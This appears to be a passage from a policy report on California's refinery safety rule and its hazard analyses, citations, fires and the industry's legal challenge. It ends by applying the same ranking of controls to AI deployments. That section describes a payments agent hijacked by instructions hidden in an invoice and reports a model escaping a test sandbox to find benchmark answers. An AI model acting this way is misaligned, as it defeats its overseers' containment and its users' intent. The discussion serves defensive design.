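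Penalties are small compared with the cost of refinery equipment. The state Labor Code allows up to $25,000 for an ordinary serious violation and several times that for a wilful or repeated one. If a refinery refused a $5 million pipe replacement on cost alone, a $25,000 fine would equal 0.5 per cent of what it saved. An order to correct the violation would matter more than the fine, because it could require the refinery to replace the pipe anyway. *Cal/OSHA proposal could multiply workplace safety fines* (Lopez, 2026) reported in December that proposed rules could raise penalties for employers across California.

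### Hazard analyses that few outsiders see

In November 2025, three years after the deadline for HCAs of existing processes, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board wrote that refineries "have come into compliance" with the 2017 rule, "with significant improvements in safety performance", although the industry still had significant upsets. The Board gave no figures. It may well be right about compliance, since Cal/OSHA can check whether an analysis exists, but a refinery can complete every required analysis and still recommend very little.

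California does not appear to have published tables like New Jersey's, which list the measures found and adopted. The HCA reports that local agencies post online contain little about older equipment.

The Board's proposals suggest that it doesn't know how often refineries reject their teams' recommendations. In 2016 it hoped that HCA reports would help to show this. In 2025, for nearly the same purpose, it proposed that the reports explain why a team did not recommend a measure. But those explanations would cover only the measures a team left out. Employers reject recommendations later, under subsection (x), and Cal/OSHA could count those rejections now by asking 11 refineries for their files.

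The best public account of how the teams work comes from Contra Costa Health, whose staff audit refineries. It described to CalEPA last-minute invitations and conveniently timed meetings, which leave little room for real participation. A worker with five minutes' notice has no time to read a corrosion report or consult the colleagues who wrote it.

Its audits had also found some refineries sending employee representatives to meetings instead of the people who operate or maintain the plant. That way, the refinery doesn't have to cover an operator's shift. But a representative who works elsewhere may not know that a valve sticks or that operators routinely ignore an alarm. Making this substitution on an HCA team could also break the rule, which requires the team to include a current operator of the process.

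Contra Costa Health had often seen the definition of a major change misread, which it blamed partly on punctuation. A refinery that wrongly classifies a change as minor skips an HCA. The agency also said that many refineries control temporary bypasses of safety systems and alarms with internal forms and a 72-hour limit, and treat a bypass as a formal change only if it lasts longer. A unit could therefore run for three days without a safeguard that its hazard analysis relied on.

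Contra Costa Health's examples show that formal participation can leave out the people who know most, which matters a great deal under a rule that depends on the team's recommendations. The examples cannot show that bad practice is typical, because Contra Costa Health gave no rates and was arguing for stricter wording.

### Citations under the rule

The table compares citations under the 2017 rule with those under section 5189, the older process safety rule. The figures come from *29 CFR 5189.1* (2026) and *29 CFR 5189* (2026), two compilations of Labor Department data whose titles put the federal prefix "29 CFR" on state rules.

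| Year | Citations, 2017 rule | Penalties | Citations, older rule | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19 | $66,601 | 200 | $235,866 |
| 2019 | 12 | $38,395 | 201 | $189,610 |
| 2020 | 21 | $234,535 | 83 | $274,895 |
| 2021 | 5 | $13,565 | 18 | $41,140 |
| 2022 | 19 | $34,740 | 95 | $141,240 |
| 2023 | 17 | $23,805 | 117 | $188,250 |
| 2024 | 23 | $75,670 | 134 | $428,715 |
| 2025 | 33 | $145,140 | 126 | $274,165 |

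Another 18 citations by mid-April 2026 brought the total under the 2017 rule to 167 and the penalties to $759,311, an average of about $4,500 per citation. Refineries do get much more attention than other plants. In 2025 the 11 refineries averaged three citations each, compared with about one for every 12 of the roughly 1,500 sites that handle hazardous chemicals.

However, citation counts are a poor measure of compliance. In 2021, citations fell by more than three-quarters under both rules. Refineries and dairies are unlikely to have all become safer that year and then less safe again, so the more likely explanation is that Cal/OSHA inspected less. The rise since 2023 could reflect more inspections, more accidents or worse compliance.

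The compilation counts citations under the 2017 rule without breaking them down by subsection, so it does not show whether Cal/OSHA has ever cited a refinery for a poor HCA under subsection (l) or an unjustified refusal under subsection (x).

FastDOL lists the 20 standards that Cal/OSHA has cited most often at the Martinez refinery, and they include five citations under the 2017 rule. One concerns safety checks before start-up, three concern incident investigations and one concerns organisational changes, such as cuts in staffing. None is under subsection (l) or (x). The refinery has 11 citations under the rule, so six are missing from the list. The five listed account for $33,300 of the $35,835 in penalties, so if any of the other six concerned an HCA or a refusal, its penalty was at most about $2,500.

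A lack of such citations may mean that refineries are accepting most recommendations, or giving good reasons when they refuse. Cal/OSHA also has few specialists, which gives it good reason to prefer cases that are easier to prove. An inspector can see at once whether a start-up check took place. To challenge a claim of infeasibility, the inspector would have to argue with the company's engineers about metallurgy, cost and time, and the agency would have to defend that judgement if the refinery appealed.

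The outcomes of appeals are also hard to follow. The Labor Department data show only the latest penalty on record, which may be lower than the original, and usually omit the reason for any change. A Chevron Richmond case that began in June 2024 still had no closing date in *Inspection #347528374*, although it involved only six minor violations and $2,550 in penalties. An open case may mean that an appeal is pending or that nobody has closed the file.

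### Penalties after fires and deaths

The largest penalties follow accidents. After the Richmond fire, Cal/OSHA issued Chevron 25 citations, including 11 for wilful serious violations and 12 for serious ones, according to ISHN's *Cal/OSHA cites Chevron nearly $1 million for Richmond refinery fire*. The penalties totalled $963,200, the most that state law allowed, according to agency statements in Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Issues $963,200 in Penalties for Refinery Fire* (2013). Chevron's profit in 2012 was $26.2 billion, which is about that much every 20 minutes. Cal/OSHA and Chevron settled the citations in 2017, about four years after they were issued.

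| Accident | Process safety rule that applied | Citations or violations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron Richmond fire, August 2012 | Older rule | 25 | $963,200 |
| Torrance explosion, February 2015 | Older rule | 19 | $566,600 |
| Worker's death at Valero Benicia, November 2021 | 2017 rule | Dozens, across four companies | $1.75 million |
| Marathon Martinez fire, November 2023 | Older rule | 9 | $188,000 |
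| Martinez Refining fire, February 2025 | 2017 rule | 20 | $188,150 |
| Chevron El Segundo fire, October 2025 | 2017 rule | 8 | $84,695 |

Most of these penalties are the amounts Cal/OSHA first proposed, and they cover violations of many rules besides the process safety ones. The Chevron Richmond penalties alone exceed the total on record for penalties under the 2017 rule from 2018 to April 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the later total excludes penalties under other rules and may reflect reductions on appeal.

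Wilful violations explain some of the gap between the older fires and the recent ones. Cal/OSHA issued six of the Torrance citations for wilful violations because it found that the refinery had left known hazards in place, according to SAFTENG's *Cal-OSHA PSM citations @ refinery (Flammables & $566K)*. The El Segundo record contains no wilful violations.

Cal/OSHA called the fine in the Benicia case its largest over a refinery worker's death, according to KQED's *Safety Agency Issues $1.75 Million in Fines Over Worker's Death at Valero*. The victim was a contract worker, and the fine covered Valero and three other companies. The 2017 rule probably played little part in the fine, since all recorded penalties under that rule for Valero's companies in California total about $53,000.

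#### Martinez, February 2025

The fire at PBF's Martinez refinery burned from 1 to 4 February 2025. Medical staff checked six workers, none of whom went to hospital, according to JEM Advisors' *Incident Investigation and Root Cause Analysis Draft Final Report of MRC Fire* (2025), an independent investigation for Contra Costa Health. Two contract workers had loosened the bolts on the wrong flange (a joint between two lengths of pipe), which was full of hot hydrocarbons. Investigators blamed human error, inexperience and lack of supervision, according to KQED's *Massive Martinez Refinery Fire in February Caused by Human Error, Investigation Finds* (2025).

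Cal/OSHA's main inspection found 20 violations, 11 of them serious. A second inspection, opened two days later, found six more and added $36,750 in penalties. The costliest citations at the refinery that July, at $22,500 each, were for violating the state's rules on hazardous waste and emergency response.

Managers at Richmond had repeatedly turned down a better pipe, whereas the immediate cause at Martinez was a mistake during routine maintenance. An HCA could still have helped at Martinez, because the task depended on workers choosing the right flange, which is a procedural safeguard, the lowest rank in the hierarchy. A team might have proposed equipment that workers could isolate and check before loosening anything. The refinery's existing HCA should show whether its team considered this.

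#### El Segundo, October 2025

Chevron's fire began at about 9:31 pm on 2 October 2025 in a distillation section that handles products treated with hydrogen. Operators started an emergency shutdown within 45 seconds, and firefighters put the fire out by about 7 am, according to Chevron's account. The company reported no injuries, according to Bloomberg's *Chevron Says Refinery Fire Near Los Angeles Is Extinguished* (2025).

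On this account, the refinery's active safeguards worked quickly once the release started. They may have prevented something much worse, but active safeguards act too late to prevent a leak, which is the usual reason for preferring measures higher in the hierarchy. One inspection at the site was still open in the latest available records, so the penalties could change.

Any recommendations from the investigations of these two fires would need a new HCA, but the local agencies have no duty to publish it.

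### Marathon's Martinez plant and the limits of the rule

Martinez has a second refinery, which Marathon converted from petroleum to renewable fuels. It began producing them in early 2023. On 19 November that year, a furnace tube burst, and the resulting fire burned a worker, Jerome Serrano, over most of his body.

California's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2024) describes the early findings of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The furnace's high-temperature alarms were set at 1,100°F, but most of the instruments on the tubes showed between about 1,490°F and 1,710°F. The automatic shut-offs did not activate. Employees later found a bypass valve open that should have been closed, which could have let diesel flow around the furnace and caused the tubes to overheat. The flow meter was upstream of that valve, so it would have registered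 the diesel whether or not the diesel reached the tubes.

The 2017 rule did not apply to Marathon's Martinez plant because the rule defines a petroleum refinery by industry code 324110, and plants that make fuel from other materials have different codes. The plant used much of the same equipment as a petroleum refinery, and Cal/OSHA considered its fuel chemically equivalent to petroleum diesel. However, the plant fell under the older rule, which has no HCA and no duty like subsection (x). Cal/OSHA issued $188,000 in penalties for nine alleged violations, according to KQED's *Marathon's Martinez Refinery Hit With State Fines Over Fire That Burned Worker*.

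Serrano's union, United Steelworkers Local 5, asked the Standards Board in January 2024 to extend the 2017 rule to such plants. Cal/OSHA supported the change because the main hazards were nearly identical to those at refineries. The Board's staff were less sure that the change would have prevented the fire. Both rules required checks before start-up that should have found the open valve, and nobody knew whether Marathon would have complied with additional requirements.

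Later that year the legislature widened the legal definition of a refinery to include biofuel plants and told the Board to consider suitable rules. The amendments the Board proposed in November 2025 do not change the industry code, so the older process safety rule appears to have still applied when Cal/OSHA fined Marathon again in November 2026. The plant's workers had gone on strike that year and Marathon had locked them out. *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* (Gross, 2026) reports that the state found Marathon had failed to train all their replacements properly. An assessment for the county after the 2023 fire had already rated the plant's safety culture at 65 per cent, below industry benchmarks, according to KQED's *Martinez Renewable Refinery Workers Strike Amid Contract Dispute, Demand Safer Conditions*.

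Neither set of fines is evidence of how well the 2017 rule works. But the plant shows the danger of defining a duty by industry code, because a company can change its raw material, keep its furnaces and no longer be covered by the rule, without anyone having decided that the hazard is gone.

### Has the duty paid for itself?

At RAND's forecast cost of $12.7 million a year, HCAs would pay for themselves by preventing one accident as costly to drivers as the Torrance explosion, at an estimated $2.4 billion, in about 190 years:

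$2.4 billion ÷ $12.7 million a year ≈ 189 years.

HCAs look inexpensive on this basis because it leaves out the cost of the measures they recommend, and the analyses prevent accidents only if refineries act on them. If those measures cost 20 times as much as the analyses, as WSPA warned, the total would be $254 million a year, and the duty would have to prevent a Torrance-sized accident about every nine and a half years to break even. Even that isn't an absurd target for an industry that had the Richmond fire and the Torrance explosion within three years of each other.

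The $2.4 billion is an imperfect measure of the benefit. Some of what drivers paid was extra revenue for other refiners, so California as a whole lost less. But the figure leaves out injuries, damage to the refinery and harm to neighbours.

Nobody has published what the refineries actually spent on HCAs and the resulting measures, so we can't tell whether RAND's or WSPA's estimate was closer. Spending near RAND's figure would not necessarily be good news, because it could mean either that the measures were cheap or that the teams recommended few of them.

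### Too few accidents to measure the effect

Even perfect cost figures would not show how many accidents the rule has prevented, because California, like New Jersey, has too few to reveal the effect. Suppose California's refineries would have one major accident every two years without the rule, or four in eight years on average. If the rule halves the risk, the average falls to two. If accidents happen independently, the probabilities are:

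| Major accidents in eight years | Probability if the rule does nothing | Probability if the rule halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 9% | 41% |
| Two or three | 34% | 45% |
| Four or more | 57% | 14% |

Two or three accidents would be unsurprising in either case. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need a period in which about 20 accidents would otherwise have happened, or 40 years at one accident every two years.

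Comparing accidents before and after 2017 is harder because other things have also changed. The CalARP rule took effect at the same time as the worker-safety rule, so nobody can separate their effects. The official count of refineries also fell from 14 in 2017 to 11 in 2025. The Marathon plant's conversion removed it from the scope of the 2017 rule, so its 2023 fire does not count against the rule.

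Counts of major incidents are also hard to interpret, because a rise might mean that a refinery is becoming more dangerous or that its staff are reporting more honestly. An incident can be major without hurting anyone, so a refinery that gets better at recognising near misses will report more major incidents.

The rule also gave refineries years to make changes to their equipment. Refineries that finished their last HCAs in October 2022 had until April 2025 to carry out recommendations that needed no shutdown, and longer for the rest. The Martinez fire happened before the April deadline, and the El Segundo fire six months after it. Accidents before 2022 are even weaker evidence about the rule's effects, because many units did not yet have an HCA.

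The fires rule out the strongest claim for the duty, that it would soon end serious accidents. They also help explain why people living nearby remain dissatisfied. At a public meeting in 2026, residents of a small Bay Area town with a history of refinery accidents called for stronger enforcement and more openness about the risks (Gross 2026, *Northern California Community Wants Stronger Oversight of Dangerous Refineries Nearby*).

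Investigators can learn more from individual accidents than from the total number. After each one, they could compare the cause with the refinery's earlier HCA. If the team had recommended a remedy and the refinery had refused it, either subsection (x) failed or the refusal was reasonable but turned out badly. If the team had listed a remedy without recommending it, the weakness is the team's freedom to choose which remedies to recommend. If nobody had thought of the hazard, a stricter duty to implement would have made no difference. Cal/OSHA has the power to obtain the documents for Martinez and El Segundo, so it could make this comparison without waiting 40 years for enough accidents.

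## The industry's challenge and the rule's present legal state

On 9 July 2019, before the first deadline for refineries' HCAs, WSPA, the industry's trade body, filed two lawsuits against the state over parts of the refinery rules. Neither suit produced a ruling. In a 2024 settlement, the state agreed to propose amendments whose wording WSPA had approved. Most of the amendments would loosen the rules. CalEPA adopted the amendments to the parallel CalARP rule, but the Standards Board rejected those to the 2017 rule, so the two rules now differ.

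### Two lawsuits on different grounds

WSPA filed one suit in state court in Sacramento under the California Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the conditions a regulation must meet. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, WSPA alleged that the Title 8 rule conflicted with the statutes it was based on and was neither reasonably necessary nor clear enough. The suit also challenged the CalARP rule.

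In comments that CalEPA reproduced, WSPA argued that the legislature had limited CalARP to listed "regulated substances" above certain quantities, but that the refinery rule applied to any amount of a wider class of "highly hazardous material". It also considered terms such as "related industrial sectors" too vague to follow. It objected that the HCA provisions dictated what a team must conclude instead of setting a goal and letting each refinery decide how to reach it.

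The first argument is serious against CalARP, because an agency cannot regulate more than its statute allows. It does not apply to the Title 8 rule, which is based on the Labor Code. The complaint about vague terms applies to both rules, although a rule for refineries with very different equipment can hardly avoid some general wording.

The federal suit concerned only employee representatives. The National Labor Relations Act governs bargaining between employers and unions and overrides conflicting state law. WSPA argued that employers and unions must bargain over job safety, so California could not decide how a union picks its representatives or give those representatives new rights. WSPA therefore considered the whole section on employee participation invalid.

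That probably goes too far. The US Supreme Court has let states set minimum standards that apply to both union and non-union workers, for example in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Massachusetts* (1985), and a requirement to put an operator on a safety team looks like such a standard. WSPA had a better argument against the provisions on whom a union may appoint, because they come closer to the bargaining relationship. A win in the federal suit would have weakened the employees' role in HCAs but left refineries' duty to carry out recommendations in place.

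### The settlement

The United Steelworkers, the main refinery workers' union, joined both suits to defend the rules. It was not a party to the *Settlement Agreement* that WSPA and the state agencies signed in September 2024, and it told CalEPA it had refused to endorse the terms.

WSPA agreed to drop both suits. In return, Cal/OSHA and CalEPA agreed to propose amendments in the exact words attached to the agreement, and Cal/OSHA had to support its amendments at the start of the process. No agency promised to adopt the amendments, and the Standards Board only had to publish the proposal and vote on it.

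If the agencies adopted the agreed text of both rules, WSPA would give up its right to challenge the amended provisions. If they adopted something else, or did not finish within three years, WSPA could sue again over the existing or amended rules. The agreement also paused the time limits for suing from July 2019 until September 2028, four years after it took effect.

Gaylan Prescott of the United Steelworkers complained that the parties had negotiated "behind closed doors" and that the amendments revived wording the state had rejected when it wrote the original rules. CalEPA replied only that the amendments would make the rule clearer and would not reduce protection. It did not explain why the state's earlier objections no longer mattered, although the earlier rejection does not prove that the wording is bad.

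The amendments affect when a refinery must do an HCA, what the team has to consider and who takes part. They don't change subsection (x) or its CalARP equivalent, so the grounds for refusing a recommendation, the bar on refusing because of cost alone and the deadlines stay the same.

### A narrower "major change"

Title 8 requires an HCA for major changes, which include new process equipment and any alteration that creates or worsens a process safety hazard. Under the amendment in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text*, every new process would still count as a major change, but new equipment, new materials and alterations would count only if they took the operation outside its "established safe operating limits".

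Suppose a refinery plans to raise the temperature of the oil in a corroding line from 625°F to 680°F, as happened at Richmond, and the line's documented limit is 700°F (an invented figure). This is probably a major change under Title 8 because it worsens an existing hazard, but it is not one under the amendment because the line stays within its limit.

WSPA argued that the existing test was subjective, so a refinery and an inspector could reach different conclusions about the same change. Operating limits would give both an objective standard. Smaller changes would still go through a management of change review, and refineries could reserve the more demanding studies for more important changes. The limits would be clearer than the existing test, since an inspector can compare a planned temperature with a written limit in minutes.

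At a CalEPA hearing, Don Holmstrom raised the problem that the company sets the limits. Contra Costa Health feared that refineries might avoid documenting limits, since there would then be none to exceed. CalEPA replied that other parts of its rule already require refineries to identify the conditions for safe operation, which addresses missing limits but not overly generous ones.

Local inspectors also gave examples of hazards that the limits would miss. A refinery could install a pressure vessel over 100 feet tall without changing its operating limits, and Contra Costa Health warned that it could skip the HCA. Kern County's inspectors noted that storing a new chemical could create a hazard because of its location alone. The CSB objected to the narrower definition twice and warned that hazards could go unanalysed "until a catastrophic incident occurs".

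CalEPA said refineries could not skip the HCA if new equipment might affect safe operation, but the rule's text uses a narrower test based on limits. A separate provision requires an HCA for equipment in a new unit. In an existing unit, however, a new vessel might not get one until the next scheduled analysis, up to five years later.

Kern County won one concession. CalEPA's first draft narrowed the definition of "major change" for every plant in the CalARP programme, but in December 2025 CalEPA restored the older definition for plants other than refineries. An alteration that worsens a hazard is therefore always a major change at a chemical plant but not always at a refinery. This is strange, since California wrote the refinery rules because refineries needed stricter ones.

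### Quantities and the search for known measures

A second amendment excludes small quantities from the definition of highly hazardous material. The threshold is the lower of a general figure (55 gallons of a liquid, 500 pounds of a solid or 200 cubic feet of a gas) and any figure specific to the chemical, such as 100 pounds for hydrogen fluoride (HF). Kerry Guerin of Communities for a Better Environment objected that 99 pounds of a substance is no less hazardous than 100.

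That is true of any threshold, but this one should exclude little because refinery units hold far larger amounts. CalEPA also said that a small vessel counts as part of a process if an accident in one could affect the other. WSPA had wanted higher thresholds but accepted these as a compromise.

The third amendment has more effect on the HCA itself. It still requires the team to search for "relevant" public information, but it no longer specifies that the search must cover measures used in the industry and measures that agencies have required or recommended.

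WSPA argued that refineries might have to search the whole world for safeguards, and that an agency could in effect change the rule by recommending a safeguard in a report. The second argument is overstated, because the rule only required a team to analyse such a safeguard, and the refinery had no duty to act unless the team recommended it.

The first point had wider support. Contra Costa Health and the CSB both agreed with the amendment, although the CSB wanted to keep the list as examples of useful information. The Title 8 proposal kept it as examples in a non-binding note. CalEPA deleted the list from its own rule but advised refineries to keep consulting the listed material.

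Communities for a Better Environment feared that refineries would pick sources that suited them. The refineries' HCA reports would then be less likely to contain evidence against a later claim that a measure is technologically infeasible.

### The team's judgment and its reasons

Under the fourth amendment, the team must consider every hazard a measure might affect and choose the measures that are, "in the team's judgment", most effective against all of them. WSPA argued that controlling one hazard can make another worse, so working down the ranking separately for each hazard may not give the safest result overall. The choice between HF and sulfuric acid supports this argument.

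Holmstrom thought the phrase would turn the requirement to eliminate hazards into "a mere suggestion". That depends on how the new sentence fits with the ranked list that follows it, which the parties to the settlement disagree about. WSPA wrote that a team could depart from the hierarchy for a particular hazard if it documented the departure. CalEPA maintained that the order of priority still applied.

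The text can support either reading. A team that preferred corrosion probes to better steel could cite its own judgment, and an inspector could cite the requirement to use inherent safety measures "to the greatest extent feasible". The state justified the amendments as clarifications, but this one creates an argument that the original text did not prompt.

The fifth amendment is the only one that clearly tightens the rules. It requires the HCA report to explain why the team did not recommend a measure it had analysed. Contra Costa Health supported the amendment.

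The Title 8 version, however, referred to measures "identified pursuant to subsection (l)(4)(D)", which covers the search of public information. The team's own list of possible measures comes under (l)(4)(C). Read literally, this wording did not require a team to explain leaving out a measure it had thought of itself, such as better steel. This was probably a drafting error, because the Standards Board described the requirement as covering whatever the team had analysed. The CalARP version refers to a paragraph that includes both steps.

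### Who speaks for employees

The existing Title 8 rule lets a representative come from the local or international union, and lets the union choose which employees sit on safety teams. Under the amendment, a representative must be an on-site employee who is "qualified for the task", and a written participation plan determines how employees join the teams. The employer provides "effective participation" if it gives advance notice and considers what participants say. It does not have to delay a study because the union has not named someone.

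WSPA said non-union representatives already had to be on site and qualified, and that union representatives should meet the same standard. It was also concerned that employees could use their right to participate to delay safety reviews.

Norman Rogers of United Steelworkers Local 675 replied that a retired worker with 35 years' experience may have written the procedures under investigation. The CSB also thought outside representatives could bring knowledge of several refineries. The union has the better case, because an HCA team must already include someone who currently operates the process. The amendment therefore excludes outside knowledge and adds little knowledge of the process itself.

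The change to team selection may matter more. WSPA said that employers and unions develop the participation plans through collective bargaining, which would preserve the union's influence. But the rules require employers only to consult employees, and Robert Travis, who works at the Richmond refinery, said his union was consulted "and not listened to". A manager who wants a short list of recommendations could get one more easily from a team that the union did not choose.

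### One text, two decisions

CalEPA took comments on its amendments for 115 days in 2025 and held two hearings. Of the 43 sets of comments it answered, only WSPA's supported the whole package. CalEPA adopted the amendments with few changes, and the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval* (2026) is stamped as filed on 10 April. The amendments took effect on 1 July 2026, according to CalEPA.

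The settlement also determined which complaints CalEPA would consider. Steven Goldsmith of the Torrance Refinery Action Alliance said his group had tried to obtain the HCA reports of the two refineries that use HF. The Los Angeles fire department said it had never received one, and a public records request eventually produced a report with all the answers blacked out. Goldsmith asked CalEPA to require publication, but CalEPA answered that this was outside the scope of the amendments. Because those amendments came from the refiners' lawsuit, the residents' complaint about the same analyses had to wait for a later revision.

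The Title 8 amendments moved more slowly. Cal/OSHA consulted an advisory committee in January 2025. The California Department of Industrial Relations gives the comment period as 28 November 2025 to 15 January 2026, and the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Public Hearing* set a hearing for the last day of that period.

In its published reasons for the proposal, the Board had advised against leaving the rule unchanged. It expected inaction to lead to more litigation, which could put the whole rule at risk. Cited employers could also use the arguments from WSPA's lawsuits in their defense. The Board nevertheless rejected the amendments unanimously in September 2026. This did not breach the settlement, which required a vote but not a particular result.

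### How the two rules now differ

| Subject | Title 8, still the 2017 text | CalARP, since 1 July 2026 | Effect of the CalARP change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major change | Includes new equipment and any alteration that worsens a hazard | Apart from new processes, only changes that exceed safe operating limits | Looser |
| Highly hazardous material | Any quantity | Excludes small quantities | Slightly looser |
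| Search for known measures | Must cover measures in use or recommended by agencies | Must cover "relevant" public information | Looser |
| Choice of measures | In order of rank | In order of rank, with the team judging the effect on all hazards | Disputed |
| HCA report | Reasons for recommending measures | Also reasons for leaving measures out | Tighter |
| Employee representatives | Can come from the wider union | Must be qualified employees on site | Looser |
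| Team members | The union may choose them | A written plan determines how to choose them | Looser |

The rules were not identical before. For example, CalEPA's text still cites replacing a flammable chemical with a less volatile one as a first order measure, but the final Title 8 rule dropped that example.

Because both rules apply, a refinery must follow whichever is stricter on each point. It still needs an HCA before installing a large new vessel, because Title 8 requires one. It must also explain why its team left measures out, at least in the report it prepares for CalARP. On paper, the rules therefore require slightly more of refineries than they did before WSPA sued.

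Local agencies enforce CalARP, but they can no longer use it to demand an HCA for a vessel that stays within the refinery's limits. Only Cal/OSHA can demand one, and it has few refinery inspectors. Contra Costa Health has therefore lost some of its authority over when safety teams must meet.

The threat of a lawsuit also remains. WSPA gave up its right to sue only if both rules ended up with the agreed text, and Title 8 has not changed. The CalARP text also differs from the agreed version because CalEPA rewrote the definition of major change in December 2025, although WSPA may have consented to this. The state could argue that WSPA must wait until September 2027, when the three years end. After that, WSPA can clearly sue if the Board still has not adopted the text.

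A new state suit over Title 8 would be narrower than the first because the argument about regulated substances concerns CalARP's statute. WSPA would have to rely more on vagueness and necessity. Its federal argument would be as strong as before, because the Title 8 provisions on union representatives are the same ones it challenged in 2019.

A separate Cal/OSHA discussion draft, *Inclusion of Renewable Refineries in Section 5189.1* (2025), would extend the rule to refineries that process renewable feedstock, such as Marathon's plant in Martinez. The settlement does not cover this change, so the Board can consider it independently of the rejected amendments.

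### Keeping the duty in force

WSPA could weaken the duty to implement without attacking it directly. There are no recommendations to carry out or refuse if a change no longer triggers an HCA, if the team never searches for a known measure, or if the people most likely to propose it are not on the team. Preserving a duty like this therefore requires as much attention to the definitions and the team's membership as to the grounds for refusal.

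Vague drafting made the rule easier to challenge. The original text did not define "effective participation" or say how far a team had to search, and each omission gave WSPA a plausible complaint. Setting a fixed notice period and naming the sources to search would have answered much of what WSPA objected to. Contra Costa Health and the CSB both asked CalEPA for a fixed notice period, but it did not add one.

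Having two bodies decide also seems to have helped. CalEPA and the Board considered nearly the same text, heard many of the same objections, and both faced the threat of another lawsuit. CalEPA adopted the amendments, but the Board, whose part-time members vote independently of Cal/OSHA, refused them. A single comparison cannot show that the Board's structure made the difference, but if one agency had controlled both rules, the looser text might now apply everywhere.

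A bill by Senator Lena Gonzalez could have given part of the rule firmer support. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 966*, describes provisions on how union and non-union employees would help develop safety plans and procedures. The bill went to the inactive file on 31 August 2026, the last day for passing most bills in the two-year session, so its supporters would have to introduce a new one.

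Putting such provisions in a statute would protect them from most of WSPA's state claims, because the Administrative Procedure Act's necessity and clarity tests apply to regulations, not statutes. The federal claim would still apply, because the National Labor Relations Act overrides state statutes as well as regulations.

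## Ranking the safety controls on an AI deployment

California's duty depends on a ranking of controls, because a refinery can replace a recommended inherent safety measure only with one of equal or higher order. Under a similar duty, a *deployer* (an organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the developer that builds the model) would need a ranking too. If its team recommended cutting an AI agent's access to customer records, the deployer could determine whether it was allowed to install a monitor instead only if the refinery's five ranks made sense for AI.

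### Earlier proposals

Engineers have applied safety hierarchies to AI for at least ten years. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, mapped four engineering strategies onto machine learning, including inherently safe design and procedural safeguards. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) defined inherently safe design as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by building an airship without hydrogen. For AI, it suggested using only models that people can interpret, and it did not accept explanations added later to opaque models. That standard would exclude nearly all of today's large language models.

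*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the refinery ranking. It starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The paper orders AI measures by whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider world.

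This order suits developers better than deployers. A hospital that buys a chatbot cannot filter the chatbot's training data, but it can choose a model whose developer did. The order also begins after someone has decided to build a model, so it leaves out the option of doing without one. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues for that option, or for simpler models, in many safety-critical settings.

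Some guidance for deployers does not rank controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists possible controls for each way that AI agents can fail and leaves the organisation to decide which are warranted.

### The five ranks in AI terms

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with orders and sends payments through the company's bank. A fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice, and the agent might follow them. The refinery ranks translate roughly as follows:

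| Rank | AI version | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| First order | No AI, or a simple rule-based tool | A program that pays only invoices matching an order exactly |
| Second order | A narrower model, or fewer permissions and connections | An agent that prepares payments but has no connection to the bank |
| Passive | Fixed technical limits on what the system can reach | An account that can pay only a fixed list of suppliers |
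| Active | Monitors and filters that detect and block | A fraud detector that stops unusual payments |
| Procedural | Human review, training and policy | An employee who approves payments over £5,000 |

The rule-based program removes the danger of hidden instructions because it does not follow instructions written in an invoice. It would still pay a forged invoice that matched a real order. Whether the replacement counts as a first-order measure therefore depends on how the team describes the hazard, as it does with hydrogen fluoride.

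The passive rank needs some adjustment for software. At a refinery, a passive safeguard works without any device operating, but almost every software limit is a program that has to run. The bank's computer, for example, has to check the list of suppliers at each payment. On a literal reading, only physical measures would qualify, such as a computer with no network connection. A workable alternative is to call a limit passive if it applies the same rule to every action, so that nothing has to recognise danger. The supplier list qualifies because the bank refuses any unlisted payee, however ordinary the payment looks.

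Fixed limits, such as a dike that contains oil, can have gaps. An AI agent may be more likely than oil to get through one, because it may try many routes around a limit while working on a task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) and found a benchmark's answers online. This is a reason to prefer removing a connection to restricting it.

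### Leaving dangerous material out of training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous information, such as how to make biological weapons, out of a model by excluding it from the training data. Under the refinery rule, this would be an inherent safety measure only if the protection were "permanent and inseparable" from the system.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how permanent the effect of filtering training data is. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on data with and without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, which were a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, and about as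 well on unrelated questions.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of material they had left out of the original training data. The filtering remained effective after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments. Attackers can use several hundred steps to undo most safeguards that developers add after the main training.

That is impressive by AI standards, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues thought an attacker would find good training material harder to get than computing power. The researchers who made the material and tests used in the experiment reported spending more than $200,000 on them and related sets.

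In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents produced only about a thirtyfold gap. Encouragingly, the effect grew with model size, but commercial models are far larger than any in either experiment.

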